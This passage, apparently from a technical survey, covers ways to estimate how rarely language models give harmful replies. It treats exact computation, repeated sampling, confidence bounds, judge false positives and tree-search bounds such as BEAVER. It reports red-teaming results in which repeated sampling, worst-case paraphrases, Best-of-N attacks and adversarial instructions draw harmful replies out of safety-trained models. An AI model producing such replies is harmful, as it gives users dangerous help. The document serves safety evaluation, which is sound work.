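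Harmful replies from a chat model may well be easier to analyze, in some cases, than logical formulas or products of primes, since the experiments described earlier found that the first fifth of a reasoning trace usually determines whether a model will comply. But when the total probability of harm is small, the exceptions can make up much of it. In the toy model, completions that open with "No" are almost never harmful, yet they account for one harmful completion in seven. For real models, the reason to think the computation is hard is that no shortcut is known, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

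### Cases that have a shortcut

If the first few tokens always settle whether a completion has the property, the property's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the qualifying prefixes. Suppose the property is that a reply begins with one of 500 refusal phrases, each given as a token sequence. After removing any phrase that extends another on the list, the probability is a sum of at most 500 products of conditional token probabilities. Pachet and Roy note that one can also sample exactly under such a condition. The amount of computation depends on the number of qualifying openings, so short openings help only if few of them qualify or if those that do can be described compactly.

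A different shortcut works for completions of any length, but it requires a finite-state model and a regular constraint. A finite-state model's next-token probabilities depend only on which of finitely many states it is in. A regular constraint is one that a checker with finitely many states can test while reading the completion from left to right. With both, a program needs one continuation value for each pair of model state and checker state, instead of one for each prefix.

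In the tight bigram model from earlier, *a* leads to another *a*, to *b* or to a stop with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and *b* leads to another *b* or to a stop with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Let the property be that the text contains at least two *b*'s. The checker only has to track whether the text so far contains zero, one, or at least two *b*'s.

After the first *b*, the continuation value is 0.9, because the next token must be another *b*. Let $x$ be the value while there are only *a*'s. Then

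$$x = 0.7x + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0,$$

so $x = 0.18/0.3 = 0.6$. A single equation has covered infinitely many texts, because every string of *a*'s leaves the model and the checker in the same pair of states. With a length limit of $L$ tokens, the program computes a value for each pair of states and each number of remaining tokens. The work then grows in proportion to $L$, the vocabulary size and the number of pairs.

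Exact computation needs usable structure in both the model and the constraint. Ending at a fixed position is a regular constraint, yet its probability is #P-hard to compute under Pachet and Roy's model. Conversely, a model that writes $m$ random bits and then stops is very simple, but the probability is again #P-hard to compute if the judge checks whether the bits satisfy a formula. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, trace the hardness of controlling properties such as toxicity to these two sources, a lack of usable structure in the distribution and in the judge.

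A transformer that sees only the last 1,000 tokens is technically a finite-state model, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 it has up to $10^{5000}$ states. Dynamic programming is practical only when the number of states is small.

### Exact answers from approximate models

When the real model and judge lack a shortcut, one can replace them with simpler ones that have one. The calculation may then give the exact probability for the replacements, but how close this is to the original probability depends on which replacements are used.

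Ahmed and colleagues replace both. Their method draws a rough sample of the rest of the text and asks an auxiliary model how likely each token would be at each position, given the rest of that sample. It then treats the positions as independent. If $s$ is the sample and $s_{-i}$ is the sample without its $i$-th token, the surrogate distribution is

$$\tilde p_s(y) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid s_{-i}).$$

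Independence makes it easy to average over every possible text. The method computes the average embedding, the judge's numerical input. It also approximates the judge as a linear function around the sample, using the judge's score there and its gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input. It can then estimate the average score from one sample and one evaluation of the judge and its gradient.

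Each replacement introduces its own error. The independent distribution can combine words that are plausible separately but not together, and it concentrates on texts similar to the sample. The linear judge is accurate only for small changes. Suppose the judge's score is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, a common S-shaped function of one number $t$. The sample has $t = -10$, as do 99 percent of completions, while 1 percent have $t = 10$ and are almost certainly harmful. The true average score is about 0.01. The judge's score is nearly flat around the sample, so the linear approximation gives about 0.000054, which is 184 times too low even if the surrogate distribution is perfect.

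Such errors matter less for the method's purpose of steering a model toward or away from a property. Ahmed and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the resulting texts had the desired property. Steering depends only on the relative sizes of the estimates for the candidate next tokens, because the method rescales the results to sum to 1. If every estimate were 184 times too low, the choice between tokens would be unchanged. Successful steering is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

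If no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$ between the original distribution and the surrogate, then neither does the probability of harm. This bound is additive, so $\delta$ must be small compared with the probability of harm to guarantee a useful estimate. A surrogate with $\delta = 0.001$ would imitate a language model very closely, but it could still give a harm probability of 0 or 0.001 when the true value is one in a million.

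One could instead train a network to predict the continuation value from a prefix, using completions that a judge has labeled. Yang and colleagues point out that the rarity of harmful completions is a problem here too. If harm has probability one in a million, a million ordinary samples contain one harmful completion on average, and a network that always predicts 0 would fit nearly all of the data.

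## What repeated sampling can and cannot show

When nobody knows a shortcut for computing the probability of a property, the simplest alternative is plain sampling, which estimates the probability as the fraction of independent completions that the judge labels harmful. This works for any property a judge can recognize. It requires no access to the model's weights or token probabilities, so an outsider can do it on a commercial service. Hidden reasoning and tool calls add no difficulty, because the evaluator runs the whole system and examines only the output.

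The number of completions needed does not depend on how long they are or how complicated the property is, although long completions take longer to generate and judge. But the number is usually impractically large for a property with probability one in a million.

### Why the number of hits determines the error

Call a completion a hit if the judge labels it harmful, and let $p$ be the probability of a hit. Let $H_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th of $n$ completions is a hit and 0 if not. The estimate is the hit fraction

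$$\hat p = \frac{H_1 + \cdots + H_n}{n}.$$

Each $H_i$ equals $p$ on average, so $\hat p$ does too, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Since $H_i^2 = H_i$, the variance of $H_i$ is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of hits has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number of hits by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

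The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The approximation holds for small $p$, and $np$ is the expected number of hits. A relative standard error of 10 percent therefore takes about 100 hits, however rare the hits are. If $p = 0.01$, that means 9,900 completions. If $p = 10^{-6}$, it means about $10^8$ completions, which at 500 tokens each is 50 billion tokens for a single prompt. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) drew a billion short responses from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, so that a behavior with probability $10^{-5}$ would produce about 500 hits per prompt and a relative standard error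 below 5 percent.

An estimate misses by more than one standard error about a third of the time. To be within 10 percent of the true value 95 percent of the time, an evaluator needs $1.96^2$, or 3.84, times as many completions as for a relative standard error of 10 percent. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend a margin of error between 10 and 50 percent of the probability. In the table below, the second column gives the number of completions that yields at least one hit with 95 percent probability, and the last two give their sample sizes for the ends of that range.

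| $p$ | At least one hit | Within 50 percent | Within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 15,000 | 380,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 150,000 | 3.8 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 38 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 15 million | 380 million |

These formulas assume that $p$ stays the same during the test. If a provider updates the model halfway through, the hit fraction estimates an average of the two versions' hit probabilities. The formulas also assume that the evaluator chooses $n$ beforehand. Someone who samples until the first hit, at completion $N$, and reports $1/N$ will overestimate $p$ on average by a factor of about $\ln(1/p)$, which is 11.5 for $p = 10^{-5}$. The average is too high because $1/N$ is much larger than $p$ when the hit comes early. Sampling until the $k$-th hit, for some $k$ of at least 2, and reporting $(k-1)/(N-1)$ removes this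 bias.

### Exact intervals for small counts

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for $p$ instead of a single estimate. The commonest textbook version, the Wald interval, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The Wald interval fails badly for rare events. With no hits, $\hat p = 0$ and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, as if the event were impossible. McGrath and Burke calculate that with about 600 samples and $p = 0.001$, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value only 45.2 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the chance of getting at least one hit.

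The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the exact probabilities of each number of hits. After $x$ hits in $n$ completions, its upper limit $p_U$ is the value of $p$ at which $x$ or fewer hits would have a probability of only 2.5 percent. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the value at which $x$ or more hits would have that probability:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k} = 0.025.$$

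If $x = 0$, the lower limit is 0. Over many repetitions, the interval contains the true probability at least 95 percent of the time, whatever $n$ and $p$ are. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. The intervals for 10,000 completions are as follows.

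| Hits | Estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00037 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 | 0.00056 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00048 | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00814 | 0.01215 |

A single hit, if the judge is right about it, proves that the model can produce a harmful reply to the prompt, but the upper limit on the probability is still 220 times the lower one. With 100 hits, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

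Clopper–Pearson intervals guarantee at least 95 percent coverage, but McGrath and Burke find that they need about 40 percent more samples than Wald intervals for a margin of 40 percent. They also conclude that the common interval types perform similarly once the sample is large enough for a reasonable relative margin, so the choice of formula matters mainly when hits are few.

As sampling continues, the confidence interval narrows between harmful replies and jumps upward at each new one. Nazeri and colleagues plot this for one prompt at two temperatures. At 0.7 they observed no harmful replies, so the lower limit stayed at zero, while at 1.0 they observed four and the limits jumped each time. If an evaluator watched such a plot and stopped sampling just before the next jump, the upper limit would be misleadingly low and the 95 percent guarantee would no longer hold.

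### When no completion is harmful

Safety tests of well-trained models often produce no hits at all. An upper limit is then the only useful one, so the evaluator can assign the whole 5 percent chance of error to it. The probability of no hits in $n$ completions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 completions without a hit, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 0.0003. The table's 0.00037 is slightly higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5 percent for error in each direction. Small tests give very weak bounds. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, a budget of 1,000 generated tokens gave an upper bound of 0.264, which corresponds to only 12 completions.

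A test with no hits in 10,000 is good evidence against a probability of 0.001, since an event that common would produce no hits only once in about 22,000 such tests. It is almost no evidence against a probability of $10^{-5}$, because the test would miss such an event with probability

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905.$$

An event with probability $10^{-4}$ has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples. If none of those samples is harmful, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply is about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. If users sent the tested prompt a million times a day, that bound would allow an average of up to 300 harmful replies daily.

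The 95 percent confidence also applies to only one prompt at a time. Suppose that an evaluator tests 313 prompts, gets no hits on any, and wants 95 percent confidence that all 313 bounds are correct together. It is enough to divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error equally among the prompts, which raises the bound for each to $\ln(313/0.05)/10{,}000$, or about $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$.

A bound for one prompt also doesn't carry over to paraphrases like those described in the first section. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 100 harmful requests and 100 to whichever of its 25 paraphrases had the highest estimated probability of harm. With the paraphrases, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4, and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Because these were the worst paraphrases,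 the increases don't measure the typical effect of rewording.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues' largest repeated-sampling experiment, described in the first section, compared a single greedy reply with 10,000 random ones. Its 313 requests come from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The requests cover six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods, and the leading models of the time refused all of them. Angell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

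The judge was a small language model that Souly and colleagues trained to rate how much a reply would help someone carry out the request. Angell and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 is the second-highest rating on the judge's five-point scale.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 |
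| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 |

For four of the five models, the greedy test found at most five requests with a harmful reply. But comparing greedy decoding with repeated sampling at temperature 1.0 changes both the number of replies and the distribution they come from, so a single random reply would be a better baseline. The share of requests with a harmful reply kept rising for every model as the number of random samples grew, which is stronger evidence than the comparison with greedy decoding.

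The last figures are not failure rates. If request $i$ has probability $p_i$ and there are $m$ requests, the expected share with at least one hit in $n$ samples is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right].$$

A request with $p_i = 10^{-4}$ has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. It contributes almost as much to this share as a request that always gets one, even though someone who sends it once is very unlikely to receive a harmful reply.

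The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples the order reversed. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many. Suppose model A has a 0.01 probability of giving a harmful reply on 10 percent of requests, model B has a 0.0005 probability on 60 percent, and neither ever fails on the rest. With one sample per request, A fails on 0.1 percent of requests on average and B on 0.03 percent. With 10,000 samples, A fails at least once on 10 percent of requests and B on almost 60 percent. Model B is therefore safer for users who ask once, but more dangerous if attackers can repeat their requests thousands of times.

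### When the judge is wrong

So far $p$ has been the probability that the judge labels a completion harmful. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a completion really is harmful. Two numbers describe the judge's errors. Its sensitivity $r$ is the share of harmful completions that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless completions that it flags. Then

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

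Suppose $\theta = 10^{-5}$ and the judge catches every harmful completion but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Ten million completions would contain about 100 harmful ones, and the judge would flag those along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of the flagged completions would be harmful.

Drawing more samples does not correct this error. The hit fraction is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the judge flags a completion, but not of the probability that a completion is harmful. As the sample grows, the hit fraction approaches 0.00101, which is 101 times the true probability of harm, and the confidence interval narrows around that wrong value. A sample of 10,000 would typically contain about ten hits, and the interval for ten hits, from 0.00048 to 0.0018, already excludes the true probability.

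When harm is rare, false positives distort an estimate of its frequency more than missed cases do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how often users see rule-breaking content. If 0.1 percent of views are of such content and the false-positive rate is also 0.1 percent, about half of the flagged views are errors. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth, but false positives can multiply it by any factor if violations are rare enough. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose labeling instructions mainly to keep false positives low. They add that the errors usually involve borderline content rather than plainly harmless posts, so an inflated estimate can still reflect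 a worse experience for users.

Published tests of judges rarely establish error rates anywhere near as low as rare-event work requires. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best judge had a false-positive rate of 5.8 percent on one set of human-labeled replies. Souly and colleagues' judge agreed closely with human raters, differing by an average of 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they had only 1,361 human-rated responses. Even if all of these had been harmless and the judge had flagged none, the zero-hit bound would show only that its false-positive rate was below about 0.22 percent.

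As the first section noted, Olmo's low figure suggests that the same judge makes far fewer errors than that on ordinary replies. If false positives were equally likely for every request, a rate of 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9 percent even if none of the replies were harmful. The rate can hardly be much higher unless the errors are concentrated in a few requests. If the judge errs equally often on both models' replies, false positives at this rate could account for only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent.

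That proviso may well be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human ratings of 6,642 replies that the same judge had scored above 0.5, which amounts to the same cut-off on its five-point scale. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22 percent. (The paper prints 78 percent beside this count, having swapped the figures for harmful and harmless replies.) The raters counted even partial compliance with many caveats as harmful, so a stricter definition would have given a lower share. Most of the replies came from jailbreak attacks, some of which produce garbled text that is hard to judge. The judge's flags could be correct more often for plain requests, but Angell and colleagues report no human check of the replies it flagged, though they acknowledge that it can err.

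Repeated sampling makes such errors matter more because one false alarm among thousands of replies is enough for a request to count as a successful attack. Best-of-N, an attack tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. This correction is rough because it ignores how many replies were flagged for each request. If 22 percent of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, a request with one flagged reply has a 22 percent chance of being a real success, while a request with ten has a 92 percent chance.

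Requests with only one hit in a very large sample are the most doubtful. If the false-positive rate is $10^{-5}$, about 1 percent of the flags are false when the judge flags one reply in 1,000, and about 10 percent are false when it flags one in 10,000. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for programs that check solutions to mathematics problems. Among problems for which only one of $N$ attempts passes the check, the expected share of false passes rises with $N$.

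### Correcting the judge with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the earlier equation for the true probability:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents as the classic correction for an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a calibration set that people and the judge have both labeled.

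The correction works well for common properties but not for very rare ones, where it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example with $\theta = 10^{-5}$ and $f = 0.001$, the hit fraction is 0.00101, and the evaluator has to know $f$ to within about $10^{-6}$ to get $\theta$ to within 10 percent. If people label $m$ harmless completions, the standard error of the estimated false-positive rate is about $\sqrt{f/m}$, so reducing it to $10^{-6}$ would take a billion human labels.

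Human labels are expensive. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. At that price, rating all 3.13 million replies that Angell and colleagues drew from a single model would cost about $5.8 million. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time, which explains why evaluators accept the model's labeling errors.

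It is far cheaper to have people check only the completions the judge flagged. In the example, they would check about 10,100 of the ten million completions, for about 19,000 dollars. Dividing the number of confirmed cases by ten million gives an estimate free of the judge's false positives. But the reviewers must be very accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 of its purchased labels and agreed with 95 percent of them. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the 10,000 false alarms, they would add 500 false cases to the 100 real ones. Having several people review each completion independently would reduce this error, except where they share a misunderstanding of what counts as harmful.

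Checking flagged completions also does not find the harmful ones that the judge missed. If a judge catches only a fifth of harmful completions, the zero-hit bound for 10,000 samples rises from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, estimates a judge's sensitivity to known failure patterns at about 18 to 22 percent. In one case the judge flagged nothing. According to the study, such a result does not limit the true rate unless people have independently labeled some of the data.

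To measure what the judge misses, people have to read completions that it has passed. Nearly all of these are harmless, which is why *A Coin Flip for Safety* left them out. Under the zero-hit bound, people would have to read 300,000 passed completions without finding a harmful one to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 are harmful. At Souly and colleagues' price, that would cost about 550,000 dollars for a single prompt.

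## Bounding harm by adding up exact prefix probabilities

A confidence interval from sampled completions always has some chance of being wrong. An evaluator who can read the model's next-token probabilities can instead search for harmful completions and add up their exact probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a sound lower bound, meaning one that holds with certainty. Subtracting the total probability of known harmless completions from one gives a sound upper bound, but getting a useful one takes far more work.

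### Harmful, harmless and unresolved

Counting its end-of-sequence token, each finished completion $y$ is a prefix event with probability $\pi(y)\,p(\text{EOS} \mid y)$. No two of these events overlap, so the harmful ones form a countable union of disjoint cylinder sets, and countable additivity gives

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_{y \text{ harmful}} \pi(y)\, p(\text{EOS} \mid y).$$

No term is negative, so the sum over any selection of harmful completions is at most $P(\text{harm})$. Let $H$ be the total probability of the completions that a search has found and the judge has labeled harmful, and let $S$ be the total for those labeled harmless. Then

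$$H \le P(\text{harm}) \le 1 - S.$$

The gap between the two bounds is the unresolved mass, $U = 1 - H - S$, which is the probability of everything the search has not yet classified. The upper bound equals $H + U$. In a tight model, a search that eventually reaches every completion brings $U$ arbitrarily close to 0.

The bounds hold whatever order the search follows. A bad search leaves them far apart but can't make them false.

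This idea was applied to other programs before language models. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) bounds the probability that a program with random inputs meets a condition. It analyzes some of the program's execution paths, then gets an upper bound by assuming the condition holds on all the others and a lower bound by assuming it holds on none. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, build a tree of a model's possible outputs but keep only the most probable tokens at each step, for example until their total probability reaches 0.9. A terminal state collects the probability of the discarded tokens. Their program computes exact results for this reduced tree, but for the full model, the probability in the terminal state is unresolved. If the kept tokens total 0.9 at each of ten steps, the tree retains only 35 percent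 of the probability.

### Expanding the most probable prefix first

The program described in *BEAVER* computes both bounds. It starts with the empty prefix and repeats three steps:

1. It selects the unresolved text with the highest probability.
2. If that text is unfinished, it runs the model once and adds every possible next token, each with its exact probability.
3. If the text is finished, the judge classifies it, and its probability moves from $U$ to $H$ or $S$.

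The program stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, or when it reaches its limit on model runs. Running the model splits a prefix's probability among its continuations without changing the total, so only the third step changes the bounds.

A small example from the paper shows the result. A user asks for a command that lists all files, and the judge counts any reply containing "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or a certain password file as harmful. With a tolerance of 0.08, the program runs the model eight times and then stops with these texts:

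| Text | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "ls -la", finished | 0.30 | harmless |
| "ls", finished | 0.18 | harmless |
| "echo ~", finished | 0.10 | harmless |
| "rm -rf /home", finished | 0.09 | harmful |
| Eight others, none above 0.06 | 0.33 | unresolved |

The probability of harm is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. Any reply that contains "rm" is harmful however it continues. If the judge also checks prefixes, it can classify "rm" (0.12) and "chmod" (0.05) as harmful as soon as they appear. This saves three model runs and raises the lower bound to 0.17. The upper bound is still 0.42 because no more harmless replies have been found.

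Always expanding the most probable unfinished prefix minimizes the number of model runs needed to leave no unresolved text with a probability above the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A prefix is at least as probable as any of its continuations, so the program works through prefixes in order of decreasing probability and expands only those above $\varepsilon$. Any other procedure that builds the tree one model run at a time must also expand all of these, or it would leave an unresolved text above the tolerance. At each length, fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ prefixes can have a probability above $\varepsilon$, so with a limit of 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the program needs fewer than 32,000 runs.

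The theorem concerns only the most probable unresolved text. Thousands of unresolved texts, each with a probability below the tolerance, can still add up to a large total. A different selection rule can therefore settle more prompts. In some of the paper's tests, a rule that favors regions where harm has already been found did so, but it needed more model runs.

### What the bounds say about five models

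In *BEAVER*, $P$ is the probability that a reply satisfies a safety property, so the probability of harm is $1 - P$, and an upper bound on $P$ gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. For example, an upper bound of 0.317 on $P$ means that at least 68.3 percent of replies are harmful. The paper calls a prompt "risky" if the bounds prove that the probability of harm is above 10 percent, and "safe" if they prove that it is at most 10 percent, so a "safe" prompt may still produce a harmful reply one time in ten. If the bounds prove neither, the prompt is "open".

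The experiments cover three tasks with 300 prompts each:

- **Privacy:** the model completes a list of names and email addresses, and a reply of up to 16 tokens is harmful if it contains one of 3,294 addresses from leaked Enron emails.
- **Secure code:** the model continues a C or C++ file for up to 32 tokens, and a set of pattern-matching rules detects insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** the model continues an offensive sentence for up to 32 tokens, and the reply is harmful if a classifier gives any prefix of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

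Every prompt includes instructions designed to elicit harm, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The table shows the paper's figures converted into probabilities of harm.

| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: average bounds on harm | Secure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 9.2–31.6% | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 21.4–43.4% | 97 / 57 / 146 |
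| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 60.6–99.6% | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 68.3–96.9% | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 76.3–97.8% | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Qwen3-4B did best on toxicity but was not clearly better than Gemma on code. On privacy, all five models were risky on about half the prompts, and the bounds were close together because email addresses are short and a few of them had most of the probability.

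The paper compares the program's tree search with a sampling method that also gives sound bounds. Sampling draws complete replies and adds the exact probability of each distinct one to the harmful or harmless total. With the same maximum budget, the tree search proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky and 1.2 times as many code prompts. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling used 13 times as many model runs. Drawing the same reply again doesn't tighten the bounds, and a single 32-token reply usually has a tiny probability. The tree search can count all continuations of a toxic prefix at once.

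The comparison leaves out plain sampling as evaluators normally use it. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough for 78 replies of 32 tokens. If 14 of those are harmful, the lower limit of a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval is above 10 percent. On most of the toxicity prompts for Gemma or Llama, plain sampling would probably reach the same verdict as the tree search with a fraction of the compute, but only the tree search would make that verdict certain.

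That certainty applies only to the probabilities the program receives. Two runs with identical settings put 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in different categories, because the software running the model returned slightly different log-probabilities.

The search takes about two minutes per prompt on secure code or toxicity, with 32 prompts running at once. All 300 prompts of a task take less than 25 minutes on one H100 processor, or on two processors for the 70-billion-parameter model. On toxicity, 73 percent of the time goes to the classifier, which has to score every prefix in the tree. The method needs the full next-token distribution, so people can't use it on a model they can reach only through a commercial interface.

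### From single prompts to many prompts and traces

Bounds for single prompts can be used to estimate how often a model is risky across a whole population of prompts. For each task, the researchers combined 32 to 50 requests with thousands of generated adversarial instructions and drew the 300 prompts at random from the combinations. Gemma was risky on 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts. The Clopper–Pearson interval for this count gives 95 percent confidence that Gemma is risky on at least 90 percent of the population.

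Only the lower end of such an interval is a bound on the true share of risky prompts, because open prompts count as not risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the interval runs from 13.8 to 22.8 percent, but 104 of the 300 prompts were open. If all of those were risky, the share in the sample would be 53 percent.

The researchers also tested whether a reasoning model's trace predicts its answer. They sampled 50 traces for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the probability of a harmful answer after each trace. On toxicity, the answer was seldom risky after a trace that included a decision to refuse (6 of 103 such traces for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and 9 of 301 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking). On code, among traces whose draft code had passed the security rules, the answer was risky after 11 of 49 for the DeepSeek model and 80 of 164 for the Qwen model. In the cases that the researchers inspected,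 the draft stopped just before the insecure line that the answer then included, so the answer did not necessarily reverse a decision made in the trace.

### Searching only for harmful completions

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but compute only the lower bound. Their program estimates a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless replies, using 64 examples of each. It then scores each prefix by combining its probability with how closely its activations match this direction, and expands the prefix with the highest score. When the judge flags a prefix, the program adds its probability to the bound and does not expand that prefix further. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still valid.

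The table shows results at temperature 1, with only the ten most probable tokens kept at each step and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The judge used keyword matching.

| Model and request | Lower bound from the search | Harmful share of sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ingredients of an explosive | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 |
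| Llama-3.1-8B, ways to rob a bank | $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, software for hacking Wi-Fi | $5.2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.047 |

In the first two rows, the search found examples of harmful replies, which proves they are possible, while sampling found none. In the last two, the bound is correct but too low to be useful, since even the lower confidence limits from sampling, 0.024 and 0.0058, are millions of times higher. Harmful replies to these requests were common but spread over many different texts, and the search found only a few improbable ones. A very small lower bound is therefore not evidence that harm is rare.

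Both programs stop at a harmful prefix, which relies on the assumption that the prefix stays harmful whatever follows. This is always true for a keyword judge but might not be for a judge that reads the whole reply. Suppose a flagged prefix has probability 0.001, but in 30 percent of its continuations the model retracts the advice and the judge rates the complete reply harmless. The prefix then contributes only 0.0007 to the probability of harm, so a "lower bound" that counts all 0.001 could exceed the true probability.

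Using a judge that never withdraws an "unsafe" verdict makes the assumption true. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a safety filter that checks a reply as the model writes it, follows this rule. So does the toxicity task above, which counts a reply as harmful if any of its prefixes is. The probability being measured is then that a reply is harmful *at some point*, which is at least as high as the probability that the same judge would flag the finished text.

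With this kind of judge, the probability of harm within $L$ tokens, which *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) writes as $H_L$, cannot decrease as $L$ increases. A lower bound from a 32-token test therefore also holds for longer replies, but an upper bound may not, since a prompt with a low probability of harm within 32 tokens may have a high one within 500.

*BEAVER* criticizes the one-sided method because it can never show that a prompt is safe. This is correct however large the budget, because even if the search found every harmful completion, its lower bound would not show that none remained. In the paper's test on 50 prompts per task, its own implementation of the one-sided search proved 6 to 20 prompts risky, compared with 8 to 47 for the two-sided program. But that test required proof of harm above 10 percent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

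### Near-copies of a known text

A lower bound can come close to the true probability when the event consists of small variations on one probable text. For example, a model may reproduce part of its training data, which can expose private information or copyrighted material. The probability of an exact copy is a single product of token probabilities, but a copy with a different dash or spelling matters just as much. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give a model 50 tokens of a training text and compute a lower bound on the probability that its next 50 tokens are within five edits of the original. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

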